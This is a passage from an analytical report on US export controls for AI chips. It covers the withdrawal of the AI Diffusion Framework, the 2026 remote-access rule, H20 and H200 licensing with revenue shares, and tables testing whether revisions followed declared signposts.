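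BIS also left much of the measurement to discretion. It did not name the benchmarks or say how to combine them. A company could decide for itself that its model was exempt only if it relied on guidance from BIS or on technical opinions from the Department of Energy and the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested AI models. The entry included the condition "should such opinions have been published", but set no deadline for publishing any. Otherwise, the company had to ask BIS to classify its model. The trigger was automatic in principle, but officials would have had to make several measurements before anyone could use it.

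BIS gave less thought to the possibility that open models might become dangerous. The preamble says only that the government would continue to monitor the risks and assess what action might be needed. BIS had made a similar open-ended promise about Chinese chip production in 2023.

### What supporters and critics expected

BIS wrote that exports to any country, even a close ally, carry some risk of theft or diversion. It cited public reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. A worldwide licence requirement would let officials see where chips went and impose conditions. BIS was more worried about model weights, because a thief can copy them and send them anywhere instantly.

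BIS was also concerned about where American companies would train their models. It accepted that they might need large clusters abroad to keep their lead, and used the percentage limits to keep most of the computing power in the United States and partner countries. It hoped that a slower spread would give officials time to understand the risks of each generation of models before the strongest ones were widespread.

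Anthropic, an American AI developer, supported the framework in April 2025 but wanted a lower limit on the exception for small orders, which was set at 1,700 H100s per buyer. It argued that smugglers could exploit the exception. The rule's definition of a buyer stopped a company from ordering through its own subsidiaries, but would not have stopped smugglers from setting up separate companies with no visible connection.

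Nvidia objected as soon as the rule came out. Ned Finkle, a vice-president, complained that officials had drafted more than 200 pages in secret, and that the rule would control technology already found in ordinary gaming computers. The complaint about gaming computers is hard to reconcile with the rule's exception for chips not made for data centres. The complaint about secrecy is stronger, because BIS asked for comments only after the rule had taken effect. It had done the same with its earlier chip rules, but this one covered the whole world.

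Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, accepted the security standards for data centres but opposed the caps on the middle group of countries. He argued that customers there would doubt whether American companies could supply them and would turn to China. Two members of the European Commission objected that the rule restricted some EU countries but not others, and said the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk.

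Much of this disagreement was about what a country in the middle group would have done when it reached its limit. BIS expected buyers to accept American conditions because they had no good alternative, while critics thought they would find one. The evidence supports BIS in the short term. Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the agency under Trump and withdrew the framework, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, and that most or all would go to customers in China. That was too few to replace Nvidia abroad. The critics' argument is stronger over a longer period, because a country that expects American limits has a reason to build data centres that could switch to Chinese chips later.

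Poland is a NATO ally, but BIS placed it in the same group as countries with no security ties to the United States. A Polish official could reasonably take offence at this even if no Polish company ever came near the cap, so the diplomatic objection doesn't depend on any forecast about chips.

### Withdrawal two days before compliance

BIS announced the withdrawal on May 13, 2025. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, a later-updated note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, the agency told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. BIS promised to formalise the rescission in the Federal Register and to issue a replacement rule, for which it gave no date.

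In its announcement, BIS said that the framework would have stifled American innovation, imposed burdensome requirements on companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Nvidia, Microsoft and foreign governments had been making largely the same objections since January.

The same day, BIS issued three pieces of guidance. In one, it warned that anyone using Huawei's Ascend chips risked violating US export controls, because Huawei had probably made or obtained them in breach of those controls. BIS had at first announced that using the chips anywhere in the world was a violation, then softened the wording. In another, it warned that exporters and cloud companies might need a licence if they knew their chips would be used to train AI models for Chinese parties that intended military or weapons uses. In the last, it listed signs of diversion for exporters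 to look for, such as a new customer with no history in the business. The guidance explained how BIS interpreted its existing rules and did not limit how many chips a country could buy.

Trump was in Saudi Arabia that day, starting a tour of the Gulf. Nvidia announced that it would sell 18,000 of its newest chips to Humain, an AI company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund. Even if each chip had no more TPP than a B200, the order would have come to 648 million TPP, or 82 percent of Saudi Arabia's three-year national cap. Two days later, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for the Emirati company G42.

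Under the framework, American cloud companies with universal approval could still have taken some of the chips in such deals, including the Emirati one, subject to the 7 percent limit. But 100,000 B200s for G42 would have come to 3.6 billion TPP, more than twice what an approved national operator could hold in one country at the end of 2025. Officials who wanted these deals therefore had a practical reason to drop the caps first.

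### Could any result have prompted the withdrawal?

The framework had produced no results for a signpost to measure when BIS withdrew it. No company had yet needed a licence under it, no country had used up a cap and no approved operator had filed a report. BIS justified the withdrawal by citing the effects it said the rule would have had.

Governments and companies can react to a rule before it binds them. In the spring of 2025, governments in the middle group might have started negotiating with Huawei, or cloud companies might have cancelled projects, and BIS could have treated either as early evidence of the rule's effects. Its announcement did not cite a count of lost contracts or a survey of buyers. BIS also withdrew the rule before the comment period closed. A few days later, after the period had closed, the official record kept by BIS and the Federal Register showed 67 comments (Bureau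 of Industry and Security, 2025).

One important new fact did emerge in those four months. In late January, DeepSeek released R1, an open model that came close to the best American reasoning models. The release raised doubts about how well limits on computing power could preserve an American lead. It could have been a reason to redesign the framework, but it might equally have justified tighter limits, since DeepSeek had trained on Nvidia chips. BIS did not name it among its reasons for withdrawing the framework.

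The withdrawal was not necessarily a mistake. Officials can see from a rule's text that it will do harm, and they need not wait for the damage before acting. New officials may also have different aims, and planners have always allowed for reopening a whole plan when its aims change. But the withdrawal was a change of policy after a change of government, not an adaptation to evidence about how the policy worked. The new officials also dropped the parts of the rule that would have produced such evidence.

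The officials who withdrew the framework kept two other rules that BIS had issued in Biden's last weeks, the December 2024 memory controls and the January 2025 foundry rule. In April 2025 they had also tightened the controls on China by requiring a licence for the H20. So they were not simply undoing everything their predecessors had left, and the special burden that the framework placed on friendly countries and American exporters probably influenced their decision to withdraw it.

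### A rule in force on paper

BIS did not publish the promised rescission for 18 months. The government's regulatory agenda listed an action called "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", but the framework remained in the Export Administration Regulations and was still legally in effect. Exporters had a press release saying that BIS would not enforce it. According to the law firm Pillsbury, companies had to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance.

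On November 19, 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked the head of the Government Accountability Office to determine whether the press release counted as a rule. Under the Congressional Review Act, agencies must send new rules to Congress, which can then vote to overturn them. If a press release that suspends a regulation is not a rule, an agency can avoid this review by announcing that it will not enforce the regulation.

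The uncertainty also affected the October 2023 licence requirement for sales to Chinese companies outside China. The framework had narrowed that requirement to high-bandwidth memory and the less powerful chips in paragraph 3A090.b, because its new worldwide requirement would cover every sale of the most powerful chips.

This drafting left a gap when BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia would clearly have needed a licence for a weaker data-centre chip, but the written requirement for an H100 now depended on a provision that BIS had promised not to enforce. BIS could argue that withdrawing the framework brought back the 2023 rule, but it had not restored that rule's text to the regulations.

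On May 31, 2026, more than a year after announcing the framework's withdrawal, BIS issued guidance that the 2023 license requirement still applied to subsidiaries of Chinese companies wherever they were. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains the guidance and traces the ambiguity to the withdrawal. That ambiguity worked against officials who wanted to keep chips from Chinese companies. A short notice in May 2025 restoring the earlier text would have prevented it.

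### The rule of November 19, 2026

BIS repealed most of the framework in an interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rule removed several licence exceptions, the control on model weights, and the exemption whose threshold moved with open models. BIS kept an exception for companies that make or store chips before delivery. It also kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips, so foreign-made AI chips remain under US jurisdiction wherever they go, even if a sale needs no licence.

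The rule restored the earlier licence requirements for China and the other countries that BIS had covered in 2023. It also extended them to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand because of the risk of diversion. Sales in those five countries to companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports them. All five had been in the framework's middle group, so the administration in effect returned to country-based licensing for a small part of that group, without publishing caps like the framework's.

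The larger change concerned Chinese companies renting computing power from data centres abroad, a practice the earlier controls on shipments did not cover. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies based in China, Macau or another embargoed country, or to their subsidiaries. This threshold equals the computing power of about 760 H100s or 330 B200s.

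The limit is less than half of what the framework would have let a buyer in the middle group import each year without a licence. It applies to the total across linked data centres, which share resources and balance work as one system, so an operator cannot stay below it by spreading its Chinese customers over several linked buildings. It also applies if an operator bought its chips for another purpose and later starts serving Chinese customers. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

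Because BIS set the threshold in TPP, fewer chips will be needed to reach it as each chip becomes faster. The framework had dealt with that problem by raising its limits for approved operators every quarter. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites to be among the main subjects of public comments, which BIS is accepting until January 19, 2027.

In the press release that accompanied the rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the President's staff for security policy. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that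 was not written by BIS."

The statement makes it harder to tell who is responsible for learning from the results, although other departments have always reviewed BIS's drafts and a rule can be sound whoever writes it. BIS receives the licence applications, exporters' reports and public comments. If the Treasury and the White House decide the rule's contents, someone has to pass that information to them, and the press release does not assign the task to anyone.

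BIS had asked the public in October 2023 how it might regulate cloud access to rented chips, and its May 2025 guidance had warned about some uses. A specific case drew attention to the problem in October 2025, when the New York Times reported that the Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia, had helped Chinese companies get round the chip controls. Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia products. Nvidia said it had found no sign of diversion. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* later reported that the coming rule could help the department answer its critics.

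The timing makes it plausible that BIS was reacting to events, and Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia are all among the five countries it added. But the Megaspeed investigation can't be the whole explanation, because Bloomberg had reported in July 2025, three months before the investigation became public, that officials had drafted restrictions on Malaysia and Thailand and planned to repeal the framework in the same rule. They kept some version of that plan for 16 months without saying publicly what they were waiting for.

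## The H20 and H200: restriction, reversal and a share of the revenue

The H20 fell just under the October 2023 thresholds, and Nvidia had been selling it in China for more than a year when the Trump administration restricted it. Pressure to control the chip grew after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. On January 30, John Moolenar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the White House to consider controlling the H20.

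### The April letter

On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. According to Data Center Dynamics, there were reports earlier that week that officials had dropped the idea after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club.

According to Nvidia's securities filing, quoted by TipRanks, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Officials said they wanted to keep the chips out of a Chinese supercomputer. On April 14 they added that the requirement would last for "the indefinite future".

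The October 2023 thresholds covered neither property. The letter therefore addressed the H20's main strength, but it left the published rule unchanged, and Nvidia's filing gave no figures. The Financial Times reported that Intel had told Chinese customers it would need a licence for chips with memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second, input-output bandwidth of at least 1,100, or a combined total of at least 1,700. Nvidia then designed the RTX 6000D for China, with memory bandwidth of 1,398 gigabytes per second, according to Reuters.

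The supercomputer risk was also already known. Since October 2022, BIS had required a licence for chips that an exporter knew would go into a machine of 200 petaflops or more at 32 bits. An H20 performs 44 trillion 32-bit calculations per second, so about 4,500 of them in one hall would reach the limit. A policy group quoted in Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* thought Tencent had probably broken this rule with H20s, and DeepSeek with the machine that trained V3. The claim about DeepSeek is doubtful, because the company said it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which total about 137 petaflops, though it may have installed more chips than it used. If the group was right about Tencent, officials had a good reason to stop relying on what exporters knew about their customers.

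Nvidia forecast charges of up to $5.5 billion for unsold H20s and materials it had committed to buy. In May it reported a charge of only $4.5 billion, because it could reuse some of the materials (Nvidia, 2025). It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement took effect.

### Four reasons for the July reversal

Huang met Trump on July 10. Four days later, Nvidia announced the government's assurance that licences "will be granted" (Kurtenbach, 2025, *Nvidia gets $5.5 billion carve-out from Trump to sell AI chips*). This was 91 days after the government had told Nvidia that the licence requirement would apply for the "indefinite future".

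Officials gave several reasons, and most of them were as good in April as in July.

The administration defended H20 sales to China by saying the chip was outdated, but three better Nvidia products, Blackwell, the H200 and the H100, were already on sale when the government restricted the H20 in April. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the United States would not sell China its best, second-best or even third-best chips, and that the H20 was the fourth-best. Trump called it obsolete in August. In April, the analyst Richard Windsor had already put the H20's computing power at 14 percent of that of Nvidia's high-end chip, according to Mobile World Live. The April letter restricting the H20 also concerned memory and link speed, and the H20 reads its memory faster than the H100 does.

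Lutnick argued that Chinese developers should stay dependent on American technology, and said he wanted to sell them enough to get them "addicted" to it. The argument rests on CUDA, the Nvidia software that most AI developers write their programs for. Developers had already relied on CUDA for years, so the same argument applied against restricting the chip in the first place.

**Huawei could supply the market instead.** David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, did not want to leave all of China's demand to Huawei. The only new evidence on this point was Kessler's June estimate that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, which weakened this argument.

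How much those chips could replace depends on the measure. If all 200,000 were Ascend 910Cs, Huawei's best at the time, each would perform about 780 trillion operations per second at 16 bits:

TPP of Huawei's output = 200,000 × 780 × 16 ≈ 2.5 billion

That equals the computing power of about 1.05 million H20s. But a 910C reads its memory at 3.2 terabytes per second, against 4.0 for the H20, so the same output would replace the memory bandwidth of only 160,000 H20s. Huawei could at best have matched the H20s' total computing power, and it had little hope of replacing them for running models, which is what Chinese companies most wanted them for.

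**The sales were a concession in trade talks.** On April 4, China had begun requiring licences to export seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. By June, some carmakers in the United States and Europe had stopped production lines for lack of magnets. That month, officials indicated that the H20 was not on offer, but Lutnick later said officials had included it in the bargain over magnets. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called it a negotiating chip used in talks in Geneva and London, and Fortune (2025) describes the reversal as part of the trade truce.

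This is the only one of the four with a substantial new fact behind it. By July, Washington knew how badly the rare earth controls hurt, which nobody there could be sure of in April. The government had also lifted some weeks-old curbs on chip-design software in early July under the same truce, so it was already trading export controls for access to magnets.

A concession may have been worth making, but that would not show that the H20 had become safer to sell. No official claimed to have found that the supercomputer risk was smaller than BIS had thought. According to Wccftech, Moolenaar objected that the chip had "played a significant role" in the rise of companies like DeepSeek and asked the Commerce Department to explain.

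The effects of the trade talks and the lobbying are hard to separate, because Huang had been pressing for the reversal throughout. He met Trump after the London talks and just before the announcement. The meeting may have settled the timing, or Huang may have learned there of a decision already made.

### Fifteen percent of the revenue

BIS began issuing the licences in August, after another meeting between Huang and Trump. On August 11, Trump confirmed that Nvidia would pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China, and that AMD would do the same for its MI308. He said he had asked for 20 percent and Huang had bargained him down.

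Lawyers raised two main objections. The first was that the revenue share violated Article I of the Constitution, which states that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The government may charge exporters for a service, but in 1998 the Supreme Court rejected a harbour charge on exports because it rose with the value of the cargo instead of the cost of using the port. A percentage of revenue has the same flaw because it rises with the value of the chips sold.

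The government could have answered that TSMC makes these chips in Taiwan, so a chip shipped directly from there to China is arguably never exported from a US state. It could also have called the payment a voluntary agreement, though a company that can't get a licence without paying has little choice.

The other objection was that the Export Control Reform Act forbids charging a fee in connection with a licence application, regardless of where the chip ships from. But a court might never have heard the case, because the companies best placed to sue, Nvidia and AMD, preferred paying 15 percent to selling nothing.

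Critics in Congress argued that a payment to the Treasury would not reduce any danger the H20 posed to national security, and that if the chip posed no danger, there was no reason to restrict it. The payment also gave the government a financial interest in high sales. At the sales rate of early 2025, a 15 percent share of revenue would have brought in about $690 million a quarter.

The government had not yet worked out how to collect its share of the revenue. On August 12, White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt said the Commerce Department was still settling the legal and practical details. Late that month, Nvidia told investors that officials expected 15 percent or more of the revenue but had published no regulation requiring it. The expected H20 sales then did not materialize.

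### Beijing discourages the buyers

On July 31, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained a back door or a way to track it. The question had some basis, because American lawmakers had proposed requiring chipmakers to add location checks to exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. In August, Bloomberg reported that officials were urging Chinese companies to avoid the H20, particularly for government work, and the Financial Times reported that senior leaders had found Lutnick's "addicted" remark insulting. Later that month, Nvidia told suppliers to pause work on the H20. In September, the regulator told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX 6000D as well.

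Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s to China in the quarter that ended in April 2025 and none in the next. In the quarter that ended in October, it sold about $50 million of H20s. Even if the government had collected its full share of those sales, it would have received $7.5 million.

The $4.6 billion is probably too high a baseline, since Chinese companies expected a ban and had reason to order early. They also still had those chips and could rent better ones abroad, which gave them less reason to buy more. But the officials who wanted to keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia had assumed that China's government would let those developers buy its chips. That assumption, which is the kind planners write down when they use Dewar's method, failed within weeks.

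### A stronger chip for a larger share

Trump met President Xi Jinping in South Korea at the end of October 2025. On December 8, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, and AMD its comparable MI325X, to approved customers in China in return for 25 percent of the revenue, according to JD Supra. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, repeats a report that the decision followed intense lobbying by Huang.

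The H200 has the same computing power as the H100, which the United States had kept out of China since 2022, but faster memory. Its TPP of 15,832 is 6.7 times the H20's. In July, Lutnick had defended selling the H20 on the ground that China would not get the three chips above it. Five months later, the administration offered China the H200, which was second on his list.

Kessler justified the change by saying that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology", according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The technology had changed, since Blackwell chips had by then replaced the H200 at the top of Nvidia's range. His reasoning was close to the "sliding scale" that Sullivan had rejected in 2022. But BIS had never announced that it would allow exports of each generation of chips once the next was on general sale, and it has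 made no such promise about Blackwell since.

The 25 percent charge was structured in a more legally defensible way. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) describes how the chips travel from Taiwan to the United States, where the government collects the charge as a tariff, and then go on to China. Because it is a tariff on imports, the charge is formally neither a tax on exports nor a licence fee. A court might still look past that form, since the chips enter the United States only to be sent on to China.

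The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15, moved qualifying applications for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, but only for exports from the United States. The same chips shipped to the same buyer directly from Taiwan, rather than through the United States, still face a presumption of denial. The bureau issued this as a final rule and did not ask for comments.

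### Do any of the conditions work as triggers?

To qualify, a chip must be below two limits, one on TPP and one on the speed at which it can read its memory.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Review for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | Below 21,000 | Below 6,500 | |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 20,800 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

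The MI325X is 1 percent below the computing limit, based on figures in Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, so officials probably started with the two products they meant to allow and drew the line just above the stronger one. They had set the 2022 thresholds in much the same way, around the A100. The rule doesn't adjust the limits as chips improve, either on set dates or in response to any measurement. The limits are useful for sorting applications, but BIS cannot use them to tell when the policy needs to change.

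Under the volume condition, the exporter must show that the total TPP of a product sent to China and Macau will be no more than half of what it has shipped to American customers for use in the United States, from the product's launch to the date of the application. If American buyers have received 1.6 million H200s for domestic use, Nvidia can export up to 800,000 to China and Macau. An application without the required certification goes back to a presumption of denial.

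This does have the parts of a trigger: a quantity that somebody counts, a value and a response chosen in advance. It would also have prevented a repeat of the A800, because a chip made only for China has no American sales, and half of zero is zero. (BIS's summary limits the policy to chips already on sale in the United States when it published the rule, but the amended regulation doesn't repeat this.)

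BIS wrote that its conditions were meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States, but a ratio for one ageing product is a poor measure of that. It leaves out the Blackwell chips that American customers have and the Huawei chips that Chinese customers have. The limit also seems to apply to each product separately, so an exporter could send half the American total of H100s on top of half the American total of H200s. The American total counts every unit since launch, so it can't fall, and the ceiling stops rising once American buyers move on to newer chips. This caps exports, but at a level that depends on how many H200s American companies happened to buy in 2024 and 2025.

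Exporters must also certify that sales to China will not delay any American order or divert factory capacity from chips of a similar or more advanced kind for American users. In principle, a US shortage would stop exports. But TSMC makes the H200 and Blackwell on closely related processes, so almost any wafer used for one could have been used for the other. BIS did not say what evidence of diversion would count, so depending on how strictly the condition is read, it could block the H200 whenever TSMC is short of capacity or never block anything.

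The testing requirement covers only the chips' performance. An American laboratory with no stake in the sale must test samples from every shipment, in the United States, to confirm that the chips perform no better than the application states. This would catch a stronger chip under a false label, but it can't show where the chips go afterwards, which is the greater worry with the H200. The rule doesn't specify grounds for disqualifying a laboratory. BIS may do so "at any time and for any reason", which suspends case-by-case review for the laboratory's clients until they find another.

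BIS relied on paperwork to address the risk of diversion. Exporters must collect the buyer's customer-screening procedures, describe its physical security, list any remote users from China and seven other places, and confirm that no military user is involved. This could give BIS good information if someone checks it.

### How officials handled the licences

On January 21, six days after the rule took effect, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill that would let Congress block such exports, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). In November the committee published BIS's licence records. Its *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls this the most detailed disclosure in the history of the export control law.

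By May 11, 2026, BIS had approved 879,868 chips for Chinese companies across 21 applications, out of more than 3.4 million requested. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026), the approvals included 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. These four companies, all of which the Pentagon has identified as having ties to the Chinese military, account for 31 percent of the approved chips.

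That may not breach the rule's ban on military users, even though it looks like a clear violation. The certification uses the export regulations' definitions of a military end user, which are separate from the Pentagon's list, and the Pentagon added some of the companies to its list only after BIS had cleared their licences. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire, a former US official, nonetheless said the figures called into question "whether Commerce conducted any serious national security review".

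Some of the details support him. Every application carried a "low" rating for the risk of diversion. Nvidia's applications named two companies, Maginfra and New Matrix. Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, called them suspected smuggling fronts, and the New York Times found their offices empty. Mast raised the possibility that BIS had approved sales to them but did not say that it had. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler pressed staff to speed up approvals. Two of them said he sometimes told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections.

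BIS replied that several agencies take part in each decision and that it had told Congress about rejections as well as approvals. Nvidia said the process had taken more than half a year and imposed strict conditions. The Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon noted that BIS had approved about a quarter of the chips requested, which is far from automatic approval. But the share approved is weak evidence either way, because companies that expect cuts may request more chips than they need.

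Few of the chips arrived, and in July 2026 Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China's government was again the main obstacle. According to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026), it had begun to license imports case by case and required companies to keep most of their American allowance outside the mainland. Storing chips in Hong Kong satisfied both governments' rules, because Hong Kong is outside the mainland but American export law treats it as part of China. By November about 600,000 H200s were in storage there, according to Reuters, and several large internet companies had each received around 10,000.

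Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. The tariff on that would be about $600 million if the chips' customs value matched their sale price. The sales figure seems too low for 600,000 chips, since it would mean $4,000 apiece, a third of what the much weaker H20 cost. Most of the stock in Hong Kong probably still belonged to Nvidia or its distributors, or its sale was recorded in another quarter.

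Those may be the last sales for some time. On November 17, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company was no longer shipping the chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason, but either Beijing's limits or politics in Washington would be enough to explain the decision. Huang had resigned the week before amid allegations about a relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation over possible chip diversion, and BIS had just issued its rule on remote access. The January policy remains in force, and Bessent said on November 20 that "the proper chip restrictions are in place". Nvidia therefore stopped the sales itself, and the conditions in the January rule played no visible part.

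### What each side compares the H200 with

Critics of the sales usually compare the H200 with the H20. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China* calls the H200 "six times more powerful", which matches the TPP figures. The comparison is fair for training, but memory speed matters more for running a model for a single user, and the H200's memory is only 20 percent faster.

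A comparison with China's own production makes their case better. If all 879,868 approved chips were H200s, their combined TPP would be 13.9 billion, and the true figure is higher because some are AMD chips. Even 13.9 billion is more than five times what Kessler estimates Huawei could have produced in 2025, and nearly 18 times the three-year national cap that the AI Diffusion Framework would have set for a country such as Poland. Mast warned in January that if Nvidia's chips were sold freely, China "would likely overtake us in the AI arms race", according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, also opposes selling China powerful chips or the equipment to make them.

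Defenders compare the H200 with what American companies can buy. It has 44 percent of the B200's computing power, and China still can't buy Blackwell or the newer Vera Rubin chips. They argue that the US will keep its lead as long as the newest chips aren't sold to China. Rasgon called the H200 shipments "a rounding error" compared with the size of the market. That is true of the shipments that reached China, but it would be a less accurate description of 3.4 million chips.

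Their more ambitious argument is that selling chips to China keeps its developers dependent on American hardware. Huang has said that conceding China's market is "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026), and in December 2026 he was still arguing that restrictions help Huawei build a protected market (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*, 2026). The mechanism is plausible, because software for a new chip improves when many demanding customers use it and complain about it. Chinese developers who switch to Huawei may not come back, but as long as they can buy Nvidia's chips, they have little reason to help improve Huawei's software, and the models and tools they publish will run best on American hardware.

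The critics' best reply is that factory capacity and memory supply have limited Huawei's output. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, an H200 sold to Tencent adds to China's total supply of chips without taking a sale from Huawei. This argument weakens as Huawei's output grows, and it will fail when supply catches up with demand. Neither side has a date for that, and the officials who chose dependence as a goal never said how they would measure it. They could, for instance, have tracked the share of new Chinese models trained on Nvidia's chips.

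The Chinese government acted as if it agreed with Huang that Nvidia's sales would slow the domestic industry when it held back imports that its companies wanted. The strategy has not worked so far because Beijing decides how many chips come in, and it has let leading companies have about 10,000 each while leaving most of the market to domestic suppliers. This may be the worst available combination for American policy, since the strongest Chinese developers get some of the chips they most need and Huawei keeps its customers.

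## Whether the revisions followed declared signposts

Officials made nine large changes to the chip rules between October 2022 and December 2025. They did not say publicly before any of them what measurement would make them act. The table marks each change on the five things an adaptive policy needs. The marks count only what officials had committed to before the change, so promises in a new rule count only towards later changes. A bare "No" in the trigger column means officials had named no figure, and in the response column it means they had described no action.

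| Change | Signpost declared? | Trigger value set? | Response specified? | Someone monitoring? | Soon enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First thresholds, October 2022 | Partly: the old aim was a lead of a couple of generations, which nobody had defined | No | No | Partly: BIS relied on other departments and the National Security Council | Can't tell: officials named no observation to count from |
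| New thresholds, October 2023 | Partly: BIS had said it would watch for evasion | No | No: only revision "as needed" | Yes: analysts and a weekly staff meeting | No: 11 months after the A800 appeared |
| Memory and tool controls, December 2024 | Yes: Chinese chip production | No: only a yearly date | No: BIS had not said whether it would tighten or loosen | Yes: BIS had undertaken to follow production | No: officials missed their own August date |
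| Foundry rule, January 2025 | Partly: BIS had described suspicious orders in 2023 | No: 50 billion transistors prompted a factory's check, not a new rule | No | Partly: BIS depended on foundries to investigate | Yes: 86 days after the press report |
| AI Diffusion Framework, January 2025 | No: BIS had asked about rented chips but named no measure | No | No | Partly: BIS had studied the size of training clusters | Can't tell: no observation to count from |
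| H20 restriction, April 2025 | Partly: chips redesigned around a "cut line" | No: Raimondo gave no figure | Partly: she promised control "the very next day" but had left office | Yes: she said her department looked at every new chip | No: 17 months after the specifications appeared |
| Withdrawal of the framework, May 2025 | No: BIS cited expected harms, not a tracked quantity | No | No: the framework provided for annual reviews, not repeal | No: operators had not begun reporting | Can't tell: the framework had no results |
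| H20 reversal, July 2025 | No: the restriction was to last indefinitely | No | No | Partly: Kessler had an estimate of Huawei's output | Can't tell: officials named no observation to count from |
| H200 decision, December 2025 | Partly: Lutnick had ranked Nvidia's chips | No: his ranking would have kept the H200 out | No | No: nobody publicly had the job of judging when a chip was old enough | Can't tell: no agreed date when it became old enough |

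A more generous reader could change most of the "partly" marks to "yes", but the trigger column would stay the same.

The April 2025 restriction on the H20 comes closest to a declared response, because Raimondo had promised in 2023 to control any chip redesigned to fit under the limits. But the next administration imposed it and cited the risk that the chip could be used in supercomputers rather than her promise, so it probably reached the decision independently.

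The AI Diffusion Framework rates lower on this criterion than its contents deserve. Its exemption for some closed AI models included a signpost, a trigger and a response, but these would have governed later changes, and BIS withdrew the framework before anyone could use them.

### How long each gap stayed open

A reader can measure how quickly BIS closed a gap even if officials never said they were watching for it. The table below shows the time between the first public document to describe a particular product or practice that the rules did not cover and the BIS rule or letter that covered it.

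| Gap | First public description | Change that closed it | Months | Result with another starting date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | November 7, 2022: Nvidia confirms the chip | October 17, 2023 | 11 | 14, from Nvidia's notice in August 2022 that it might offer alternatives |
| H800 | March 2023: Nvidia introduces the chip | October 17, 2023 | 7 | 12, from the October 2022 rule |
| H20 | November 9, 2023: analysts publish its specifications | April 9, 2025 | 17 | 14, from Nvidia's first orders |
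| High-bandwidth memory sold separately | October 17, 2023: BIS tells foundries to treat it as a warning sign | December 2, 2024 | 14 | 26, from the October 2022 rule |
| Chips rented in data centres abroad | October 17, 2023: BIS asks the public how to regulate them | November 19, 2026 | 37 | 13, from press reports of the Megaspeed investigation |

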